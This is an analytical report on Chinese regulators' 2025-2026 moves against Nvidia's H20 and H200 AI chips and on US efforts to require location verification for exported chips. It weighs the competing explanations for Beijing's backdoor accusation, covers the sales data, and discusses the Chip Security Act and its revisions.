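Early reports overstated the instruction's reach. The *Financial Times* first wrote that it covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The specific order the sources described concerned the RTX Pro 6000D. People who say China banned Nvidia in September are often repeating the uncorrected version.

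The newspaper linked the instruction to Beijing's efforts to build up its own chip industry and compete with the US. None of these reports mentions a security flaw in the RTX Pro 6000D or a claim that anyone could track it or switch it off. The instruction came from the cybersecurity regulator, so companies might have assumed a security motive, but the regulator's involvement is weaker evidence of one than a stated reason would be.

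On 15 September, the same week, China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. According to Nvidia's quarterly report, the regulator objected that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US export rules. News of the RTX instruction came only days later (Gordon 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*), but nothing published shows that the two agencies coordinated.

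Huang told reporters in London that he was "disappointed with what I see". He added that China and the United States had larger matters to settle, according to ICT Business' *China Ordered Domestic Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chips*.

### Customs checks and state-funded data centres

In October the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese customs officers had started checking chip shipments closely at major ports. Its sources said the officers first wanted to make sure that companies had followed the earlier guidance and stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips, and later looked for smuggled chips too. The stated reasons for the checks involved security only to the extent that it had been the reason for the guidance.

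On 5 November Reuters reported, citing two sources, that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators had ordered such data centres that were less than 30% complete to remove all installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), which carried the story, the order was meant to support domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and was likely to affect the American companies AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia.

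A longer version of the Reuters story, carried by LexisNexis, lists the H20 among the chips covered, along with Nvidia's more powerful H200 and B200. US rules at the time barred Nvidia from selling the H200 or B200 to China, but Chinese buyers could get them through grey-market dealers. A defect found in one chip cannot explain a rule that applies to every foreign AI chip. A general distrust of foreign hardware could, but the reports emphasise industrial policy.

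If projects closer to completion were exempt, that also suggests cost mattered, because removing chips from a nearly finished data centre wastes much more money than changing the plans for one that has hardly begun.

### What Beijing said openly

Chinese officials made two relevant public statements but did not tell anyone to stop buying the H20 in either. The CAC's statement of 31 July was about security but was addressed to Nvidia, and the antitrust finding of 15 September concerned Nvidia's treatment of its customers. The public learned of the instructions to buyers only through unnamed sources.

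The policy is hard to document. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of government trade measures, records that the government "reportedly" banned purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D and classifies the legal instrument as unclear. The entry dates the measure to 17 September, the day the news came out.

Informal guidance lets officials treat companies differently, relax the guidance without announcing a change of policy, and avoid giving Washington a written trade barrier to complain about. It also leaves Nvidia with no published decision to appeal. Buyers have reason to be cautious when the guidance is vague, because a company that misreads it could annoy three agencies at once.

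Reuters, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* each reported, from their own sources, that companies were under pressure not to buy Nvidia's chips. Their agreement makes the general picture fairly reliable, although some of the sources may have worked for the same few companies. The best evidence from a named source is Nvidia's November filing, in which the company told investors that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and had restricted them from "purchasing, importing, or using" its data-centre products. Nvidia can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so its statement carries more weight than another anonymous quotation.

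### Nvidia's sales figures

Nvidia's financial year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar, so the quarter it calls the third of 2026 ended in October 2025. These are the company's figures for the H20, with the quarters given by their real dates:

| Quarter ending | H20 sales | Effect of H20 inventory on costs |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $4.5 billion charge |
| 27 July 2025 | about $650 million, none to customers based in China | $180 million gain |
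| 26 October 2025 | about $50 million | insignificant |

The April ban caused the first-quarter charge. The next quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge, according to NVIDIA (2025).

The lack of Chinese sales in the July quarter can't be used to judge the effect of the backdoor accusation, because the American licence requirement was in force throughout and the quarter ended four days before the summons. The October quarter is a better test, because it began on 28 July and included the summons, the August notices and the RTX instruction. Nvidia had American licences for part of that quarter and had said it could ship at least $2 billion of H20s. It sold $50 million, or 2.5% of that minimum.

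At about $12,000 a chip, $50 million would pay for roughly 4,000 H20s, a tiny part of Nvidia's inventory. The 15% that the US government expected to receive would have come to $7.5 million.

In NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and an increasingly competitive Chinese market. The CAC may therefore not explain the whole shortfall, since some buyers may have found Chinese chips good enough. But competition is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Reuters had found large companies asking about their H20 orders at the start of September, and Chinese chips cannot have improved that much in a few weeks.

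Nvidia wrote in its quarterly report that China had publicly questioned the H20 after American lawmakers proposed mandatory features in its chips, and that this had discouraged customers from buying. It concluded that draft bills could hurt its business even if they never became law. Nvidia had a strong interest in saying so, because it was opposing those bills at the time. Its sequence of events is accurate, but the reported guidance also had other causes, including Lutnick's remarks and the wish to help Chinese chipmakers, and the sales figures don't show how much each one mattered.

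Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2026 assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. The company put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, down from 95% in 2022. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, it shipped no data-centre chips of the H20's generation to China, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026).

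## The H200 in 2026 and what it reveals about Beijing's motives

In December 2025, when Nvidia was selling almost no H20s in China, the US government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy a much stronger chip, the H200. The German broadcaster DW (2026) estimates that it performs about six times as well as the H20. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Nvidia probably has the same control over their firmware. If Chinese officials opposed the H20 because they thought someone in America could switch it off, they had much the same reason to oppose the H200. If they mainly wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, they had less reason to oppose it, because no Chinese chip could match the H200 for training large AI models.

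### Washington's terms

The decision followed a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang. In January 2026 US officials began to consider H200 licence applications one by one, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. They also imposed a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China first had to pass through the United States, where the government collected the tariff. As an import tax, the tariff probably avoided the constitutional problem with the H20 deal.

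The detour gave American agencies a chance to handle every licensed chip before its Chinese buyer did. US agents had already hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers. A Chinese regulator therefore had more reason to fear tampering with the H200 than with the H20.

Washington also wanted Nvidia to check who its customers were, to keep the chips from China's military. Nvidia had not accepted this condition as drafted by early February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). Chinese officials had worried in 2025 about what their companies were disclosing to the US government in order to buy H20s, and the new condition must have added to that worry.

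David Sacks, who handled AI policy at the White House, argued that selling such chips would hurt Nvidia's Chinese competitors and keep them from trying harder to catch up, DW reported. Sacks was addressing American critics of the sale, but his argument was also a good reason for Beijing to limit it.

### Beijing's holds and approvals

The US cleared H200 exports to China on 13 January. *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Chinese customs officials then told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country. According to DW, the authorities gave no reason and did not say whether the instruction was temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it covered existing orders or only new ones. The Information reported that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research projects with universities.

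Two weeks later the policy had changed. On 28 January three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that China had approved its first H200 imports, in a story TRT World published as *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and other companies were waiting for later approvals. Chinese companies had by then ordered more than 2 million at $27,000 each, about five times the number approved, and Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

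Officials were still working out the conditions. One of Reuters' sources said the licences were so restrictive that customers were not yet placing orders under them, according to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*. Officials had earlier told companies to buy H200s only when necessary. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200* reports that they had also discussed requiring buyers to take a fixed proportion of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase.

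For months, almost no H200s reached China. On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Beijing was only partly responsible for the delay, since Nvidia was still negotiating its licences with Washington that month. By May the US had reportedly approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

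The Information reported that month that Chinese officials had set out a narrower policy. Companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than half of January's figure.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China was now licensing imports case by case. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them, but it did not have enough electricity to run them.

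### The stockpile in Hong Kong and the halt in November

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the previous few months, and small numbers had also come in through intermediaries.

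Because of the shortage, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan at the end of October for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $900,000, or over $110,000 a chip if one ignores the rest of the server. Nvidia's customers had expected to pay $27,000 a chip. With so many chips waiting in Hong Kong, Chinese policy was now at least as important a cause of the high price as American policy.

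On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough for about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Its forecast for the following quarter, which includes December 2026, assumed no such sales. At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost about $16 billion, far more than Nvidia's Hopper sales in China that quarter. Reuters did not say who owned them.

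Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents it as Nvidia's choice to leave the market, citing Washington's recently tightened rules and the committee on national security and export controls that Nvidia's board had set up. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". But Beijing was already refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia may have had few sales left to give up.

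### Whether the tracking claim came back

Reuters attributed Beijing's limits on the H200 to a reluctance to depend on American technology. Its two November stories do not mention backdoors, location tracking or remote shutdown, and DW's account of the January hold gives no security reason for it. If Chinese officials repeated the accusation they had made against the H20, they did so much less publicly.

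Beijing could have cited two new developments in a public argument against the H200. The chips went through the United States, where officials wanted them tested before shipment, and Nvidia had begun to offer its customers optional location software.

This silence is only weak evidence about what officials believed. They gave most of their instructions in private in 2025 and may have done the same in 2026. A warning in a Chinese newspaper or on an agency's WeChat account might also have gone unreported abroad. Still, if the CAC had found a working kill switch in the H20, it would have had a strong argument for keeping out the H200, and nobody has reported that it made that argument.

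### Three explanations for the accusation

Analysts and commentators have offered three main explanations for what the CAC did in July 2025: officials really feared that the US could disable the chips, they wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, or they were bargaining with Washington. These explanations lead to different but partly overlapping expectations.

| | Fear of remote shutdown | Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Bargaining or signalling |
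|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after officials learn of the danger | When American chips are about to take orders from Chinese ones | Close to trade talks and summits |
| Evidence | Officials test the chips, perhaps in secret | A plausible complaint is enough | A vague complaint that officials can later drop |
| Chips targeted | All chips that an American company can update, including those already in use | New purchases of chips that Chinese companies can replace | Whichever chips matter most to Washington |
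| Later approvals | Few, with technical safeguards | For jobs that Chinese chips do badly | In return for concessions |

### Fear of remote shutdown

The best evidence that Beijing was really afraid comes from George Chen, who wrote about the summons for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group. Sources close to the CAC told him that the regulator wanted to show its concern about future security risks, after warnings that the US might threaten China by disabling Nvidia's chips remotely. They said the regulator also wanted the meeting to warn Nvidia and other American chipmakers.

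On this account, the word "future" implies that the CAC needed only to believe that Washington might put a kill switch into later chips, or order Nvidia to add one through an update, even if it did not believe the H20 already had one. American lawmakers were openly discussing such controls, so the worry was reasonable. But people close to a regulator have an interest in making its motives sound respectable, and Chen does not name them.

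According to Asia Times, the Chinese technology columnist Wang Xinxi wrote that Nvidia might already have added location tracking, before Congress had passed any law requiring it. He pointed out that the chips have private areas of encrypted data, which would make a backdoor technically possible. Encrypted storage also protects the chip owner's secrets, so its presence is a reason to inspect a chip but only weak evidence of a backdoor.

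The CAC's timing is consistent with a fear of backdoors. Cotton introduced his bill in May 2025 and the CAC waited until the end of July, but the US was blocking H20 sales for most of that period, so there were few purchases to warn against. The Ministry of State Security's warning in July also shows that at least one other powerful agency was thinking about backdoors, apparently without prompting from the trade negotiators.

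The lack of published evidence makes a specific fear about the H20 less credible. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, doubted the accusation at the time for that reason, and the CAC has published nothing since that would answer him. The lack of evidence is a much weaker reason to doubt a fear of what Washington might do later, because no laboratory could confirm that fear by taking apart an H20.

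China's treatment of the chips it already had is harder to reconcile with strong fear. A kill switch in those chips would have been at least as dangerous as one in new chips, yet officials mainly discouraged new purchases. The one known order to remove chips applied to unfinished, state-funded data centres, and Chinese companies were still using H20s widely in August 2026. Removing so many working chips would have been very costly, so officials might have left them in place despite fearing them. But they don't seem to have ordered cheaper precautions either, such as disconnecting the chips from the internet.

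Organisations close to the Chinese state also kept acquiring Nvidia's chips. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) cites procurement records showing that a university with strong ties to military research obtained H200s. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that newer Nvidia chips that the US had banned from China were found in the network of a state-owned telephone company. The buyers may have isolated their machines, or may not have asked Beijing first. Even so, a government worried about sabotage would want to keep American chips away from these users most of all, and the CAC's warning did not stop them from acquiring the chips.

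### Protection of Chinese chipmakers

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick had said in July 2025 that selling the H20 could help slow Huawei's growth in the Chinese market, according to Geopolitechs. News of Nvidia's extra H20 order then came out just before the summons. If Beijing wanted to save those sales for Huawei and its smaller rivals, this was the time to act.

The choice of chips also fits an effort to promote domestic ones. In 2025 officials discouraged purchases of the H20, which Chinese chips could roughly match or beat in computing power. In 2026 they let in some H200s, which Chinese chips could not match. The H200 is far more useful to Chinese developers, but it is no safer than the H20 if the accusation was right about Nvidia's technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by Technopolis News, said Beijing would rather build up demand for its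 own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

The conditions attached to the H200 look like industrial policy too. Making a company buy Chinese chips along with its H200s guarantees sales for Chinese manufacturers but does nothing to find or block a backdoor. None of the reported conditions requires Nvidia to show anyone its source code, or buyers to keep the chips on an isolated network.

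The division between training and inference is ambiguous evidence of Beijing's motives. Chinese chips were better suited to inference, so reserving that work for them helped domestic companies. But the same division might also have made sense as a security precaution. A company can train a model on machines with no internet connection, whereas a chatbot has to stay online, and millions of people would notice if its chips stopped. The Information did not report which of these reasons officials had in mind, if either.

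The aim of protecting Chinese chipmakers does not by itself easily explain why the CAC raised tracking and shutdown. The government could have discouraged purchases without a public summons, as it apparently did before and after this one. The CAC may have raised them simply because a security complaint is easier to defend than an open preference for local companies. The complaint also gave private companies a reason to obey that did not depend on Chinese chips being as good as Nvidia's.

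Large Chinese orders for Nvidia cards in 2026 are hard to reconcile with either protectionism or fear of a kill switch as Beijing's motive. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. A year earlier, the CAC had told companies to cancel orders for a similar product. Reuters reported orders, not deliveries, so Beijing may have intended to stop these as well. But companies that expected to lose the cards to a Chinese import ban or an American kill switch would have been unlikely to order so many.

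### Bargaining with Washington

Chen thought the summons was probably a political signal aimed mainly at people in China. He thought Beijing wanted to show strength after the American AI Action Plan and to present itself as a buyer that could walk away. Because the CAC had allowed sales to continue, he expected large Chinese companies to keep buying plenty of H20s. Sales almost stopped instead. The summons may still have been a signal, but the government was evidently willing to do more than send one.

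Beijing had something to gain by rejecting the H20, which strengthens the case that it was bargaining. The US had agreed to resume H20 shipments after talks in London in June 2025, in which China agreed to resume exports of rare earths. By treating the H20 as a danger, China could avoid owing the US anything for it. Chen Kai, a writer in Fujian province quoted by Asia Times, made a similar point. He said the Trump administration had expected gratitude and easy access to rare earths, not a security inquiry into Nvidia. He also imagined what would happen to American chip shares if China extended such inquiries to other companies.

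Four months after the summons, Washington offered China the H200. If Beijing had made the accusation as a bargaining tactic, this is the kind of result it would have hoped for, but Huang had been lobbying the White House for months and might have succeeded anyway. No public record shows Beijing offering to drop its complaint about the H20 in return for a better chip.

In January 2026 two American analysts interpreted the hold on the H200 as bargaining. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group said Beijing wanted larger concessions on technology controls when Trump visited in April. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said Beijing believed the US was so keen to sell AI chips that it would give way on export licences under pressure. Then, during a visit by Huang, China approved imports of the first 400,000 H200s. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia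 H200 chip imports* (2026) presented the approval as a sign that relations were improving before Trump's trip.

These readings are plausible, but bargaining can explain almost any decision. A refusal puts pressure on Washington and an approval rewards it, so neither could count against the theory. It would be easier to test if Beijing had said what it wanted and relaxed its policy once Washington agreed. Instead, officials were still holding back most of the H200s in November, seven months after the visit was due. Restrictions that last this long and hurt China's own companies this much start to look like settled policy rather than a bargaining tool.

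### How the motives fit together

One policy can serve all three motives. A country that depends on American chips can lose the use of them through a kill switch or lose its supply through an ordinary export ban, as China did in April 2025 when US officials sent Nvidia a letter. Nvidia's unexplained halt in November 2026 had a similar effect. Buying from Huawei protects against all of these. Officials can therefore support domestic chipmakers for security reasons, and they may not sharply distinguish that support from security itself. One commentator quoted by Asia Times made both arguments in two sentences, writing that Chinese companies must stop using the H20 if it had any security loophole and that those using Chinese chips would win in the end.

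Different agencies may also have wanted different things. The CAC handles cybersecurity, the industry ministry and the planning agency oversee the growth of Chinese industry, and the Ministry of Commerce handles trade talks. CAC officials could have sincerely worried about a remote shutdown while officials elsewhere welcomed their warning for other reasons. There may therefore be no single answer to whether "Beijing" was sincere.

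On balance, Beijing's wish to depend less on American chips by building a domestic industry best fits the events from July 2025 to November 2026. It accounts for the pressure on new purchases, the broad rule for state-funded data centres, and the small, grudging approvals for a chip that China could not yet replace. Fear of future American controls probably contributed to that wish, and it explains why the CAC made this particular accusation. Bargaining may have affected when officials acted, but it explains less about what they did.

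### Accepting a risk for a better chip

China's approval of the H200 is strong evidence that officials were not confident that Nvidia's Hopper chips had a working kill switch. If they had been, they would hardly have agreed to let the country's three largest internet companies buy 400,000 more. The approval is much weaker evidence against a more moderate security concern. Officials could have thought that a shutdown was unlikely but possible, and decided that the risk was worth taking for the H200, which is six times as fast, but not for the H20.

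Limiting the number of H200s would also have limited the damage from a remote shutdown. A company that gets a tenth of its computing power from H200s would lose only that tenth if someone disabled them, but would have to stop work if it used nothing else. Concern about a shutdown could therefore explain both the small quotas and the proposal to bundle H200s with Chinese chips, even though neither would make the H200s themselves safer.

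China also has a technical reason to trust the H200 somewhat more than the H20. Nvidia sells the H200 around the world, so Yuyuan Tantian's argument that a backdoor in the H20 would cause no collateral damage does not apply to it. This is less reassuring because the chips bound for China pass through the United States first, and someone could alter only those. If Chinese officials made this comparison before approving the H200, they have not said so publicly.

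## Location checks and American law after the episode, December 2025 to December 2026

American work on location checks continued after China's accusation. A month after the summons, Huizenga drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would have attached the Chip Security Act to a larger measure, apparently that year's defence bill. The attempt failed, but a revised version had far more support a year later. In the meantime, Nvidia announced its own software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

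### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. It lets customers monitor how their chips are performing in different data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the same data could indicate which country the chips are in, but would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling.

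*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia estimates a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. This is the same principle as delay-based location verification, with Nvidia's servers as the landmarks. The feature would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H20.

Customers choose whether to use Fleet Intelligence, and those who turn it on know about the monitoring. The software can therefore be consistent with Reber's August 2025 denial, in which he wrote that optional software under the user's control was not a hardware backdoor.

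The announcement weakens Huang's May 2025 statement that finding the chips after sale was impossible, since seven months later Nvidia was working on a way to do it. In hindsight, the CAC's claim that tracking technology was mature looks more reasonable than its claim about remote shutdown. But software that a customer installs on a later generation of chips is hardly evidence that the H20 was secretly reporting its location in July.

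Voluntary software also does little against smuggling, because a smuggler can leave it off. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) therefore wanted Congress to make location checks compulsory. Reber's defence depended on the feature being optional, so it would not cover a compulsory check.

### The H100 demonstrations

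Independent developers had already tried the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in one demonstration the landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out computing capacity in Google's data centres. The chip used its existing attestation feature, so it needed no hardware changes.

The H20 uses the same die as the H100, so it could probably do the same with suitable software. But the demonstrations needed the chip operator's cooperation, whereas the CAC was worried about tracking without the owner's knowledge.

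Much less public evidence exists on how well the method performs. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary". Neither they nor Transformer nor Dorsey gives the number of chips, the measured delays or the share of honest chips that passed. A trial with a few well-connected chips would also be much easier to run than a system covering hundreds of thousands of chips behind different companies' firewalls.

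The CAIS Action Fund puts the precision of such checks at about 50 miles, or 80 km. For a signal in optical fibre, a round trip of that length takes 0.8 milliseconds:

2 × 80 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.0008 seconds

To guarantee that a chip was within 50 miles, the server would have to receive the reply in that time, including the time the chip took to sign it. Each additional millisecond would add 100 km to the limit. Precision of 50 miles is therefore possible only with a nearby server, a good connection and a very quick reply. Dorsey claims only country-level precision, which would be enough to distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai.

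### Identifying a chip without a secret key

A location check that times a chip's reply must also confirm that the right chip sent it. A secret key can do this, but Tee and Happel tested their own alternative, which recognises a chip by tiny differences that arise during manufacture.

Their program makes a chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies between chips, and the program records this order over many rounds as the chip's fingerprint. The server sends a number, called a seed, that changes which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner cannot pass later checks by resending an earlier answer.

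Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A server would later choose one of those seeds, request the matching fingerprint, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the record. This could work without changes to the chip's design, but registering chips already sold would require their owners' help.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and the other two as tests. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

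These are good results for a first test, but 24 chips offer few chances for two to look alike. Tee and Happel expect a larger system to need more fingerprints from each chip. They also did not establish that a fingerprint would stay the same after the chip was shipped, turned off and on, or run at a different temperature.

The time the program takes is a bigger problem for location checks. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, while the round trip between Singapore and Shanghai can take as little as 38 milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1.3% faster could hide that whole distance. Tee and Happel warn that an owner might do this by improving the code or overclocking the chip (running it above its normal speed). They also do not rule out that someone could simulate a chip well enough to answer without it. Until researchers solve these problems, a timed reply signed with a key is the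 more practical method, even though someone might steal the key.

### Location checks compared with inspections

Avellar and Grunewald compared ten ways of checking that buyers obey export rules. They thought the government or companies could introduce all ten within about a year. These are their ratings for five methods of locating chips. "Novel" means that nobody yet uses the method to check compliance with export controls.

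| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the chip's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote inspection by fixed camera | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Check of export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |

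The ratings are the judgments of two researchers, Avellar and Grunewald. Grunewald works at IAPS, the institute that published the original delay-based proposal. "High" seems generous for a method that nobody has tried on a large scale. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method can't detect a chip diverted during shipping or storage, because the chip must be installed and connected before it can reply. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could also falsify the timings.

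Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, that range is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the higher annual figure is about 0.5 per cent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from Hopper chips in China in the quarter to October 2026.

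Inspections can reveal things that a timed message cannot, but smugglers can deceive inspectors too. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they had already sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working copies with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. A cryptographic challenge to each machine would have exposed the copies, because a non-working server cannot sign a reply.

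Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the methods. Timed checks could run continuously and alert officials, who could then order a video inspection or a visit for any suspicious chip. Officials could also ask the owner to send a particular chip to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chip were secretly in another country. Removing a few chips would not disrupt a large data centre much. In one set of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about five a year (0.45%) because of faults.

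BIS could not easily do all this by itself. Avellar and Grunewald say the agency has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the administration's 2027 budget request of $450 million for it would be enough. They therefore want exporters or independent auditors to do much of the work.

### The committee vote and the industry's objection

The Super Micro case gave the Chip Security Act new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Prosecutors announced the charges a week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the bill on 26 March. The committee approved it, by 42–0 according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the committee may have held a recorded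 vote afterward.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) confirms that the committee ordered the bill reported that day, sending it to the full House. The office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also expected the law to lead BIS to refuse more export licences.

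The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill that month. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted by Newsroom America. It had made a similar argument in July 2025, before the summons, in a joint letter with the technology group TechNet and others. The groups asked Congress to arrange a full review of technical feasibility and standards before passing a law, according to Transformer.

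The CAIS Action Fund replied that trade associations were demanding proof from a "global deployment" while opposing the deployment that could provide it. The associations had a better argument about data centres that operators keep off the internet, where chips cannot respond to an outside server. The bill's supporters pointed out that such data centres could use on-site audits instead.

"Untested" was fair if the association meant a large commercial system. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to accept, because Nvidia was developing location software on the same principle for its own customers. It also makes little sense as an objection to the whole bill, which by then accepted methods as basic as counting the chips in a building.

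Backers of the bill mostly cited smuggling rather than the H20 dispute. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast said the US needed confidence that exported chips would not "end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Huizenga's office also described the bill as a response to smuggling into China.

The dispute had a more visible effect on the lobbying around the bill. The CAIS Action Fund responded to the title of Nvidia's August 2025 denial, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", by saying that it wanted none of them either. It argued that a chip with a location check would keep working normally even if someone moved it to a forbidden country. The check itself would not disable the chip, although officials could later use the result to justify other action.

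The group was less convincing about surveillance. It wrote that companies would hold the location data and notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But successive versions of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information, so a foreign customer could reasonably treat a location check by Nvidia as one by the US government.

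### How the bill changed

On 28 June 2026, Huizenga offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), evidently meant for the House's next defence bill. It differs from the bill he and Cotton introduced in May 2025 in several ways that matter for the Chinese accusation.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
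| Purpose of the first mechanism | To verify the chip's location | To verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
| On-site audits | Not listed | An accepted method |
| Physical changes to the chip for location checks | Not excluded | Not ordered by the Act |
| Kill switch | Study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips | No such study, and no order to require a kill switch |
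| Later mechanisms | The Secretary must require those judged appropriate | The Secretary may require them |

The kill-switch clause was already in the draft of 15 July 2025, two weeks before the summons, so it was not a concession to Beijing. It still does not ban a kill switch, and its wording on cybersecurity is now slightly weaker. The 2025 draft ruled out any order for mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and the 2026 text narrows this to mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" it.

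Dropping the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips matters more, because that study was the bill's most direct route to a kill switch. The 2026 text also drops the study of ways to verify what a chip is computing and the provision letting the Secretary choose additional mechanisms to achieve any national-security or foreign-policy objective.

Under the new bill, the Secretary would still assess "any other method" judged appropriate for preventing the unauthorised use of chips, and the Commerce Department's existing enforcement powers would remain unchanged. Chinese officials who feared what Washington might do later would find this bill less threatening than the old one, but it would not fully reassure them.

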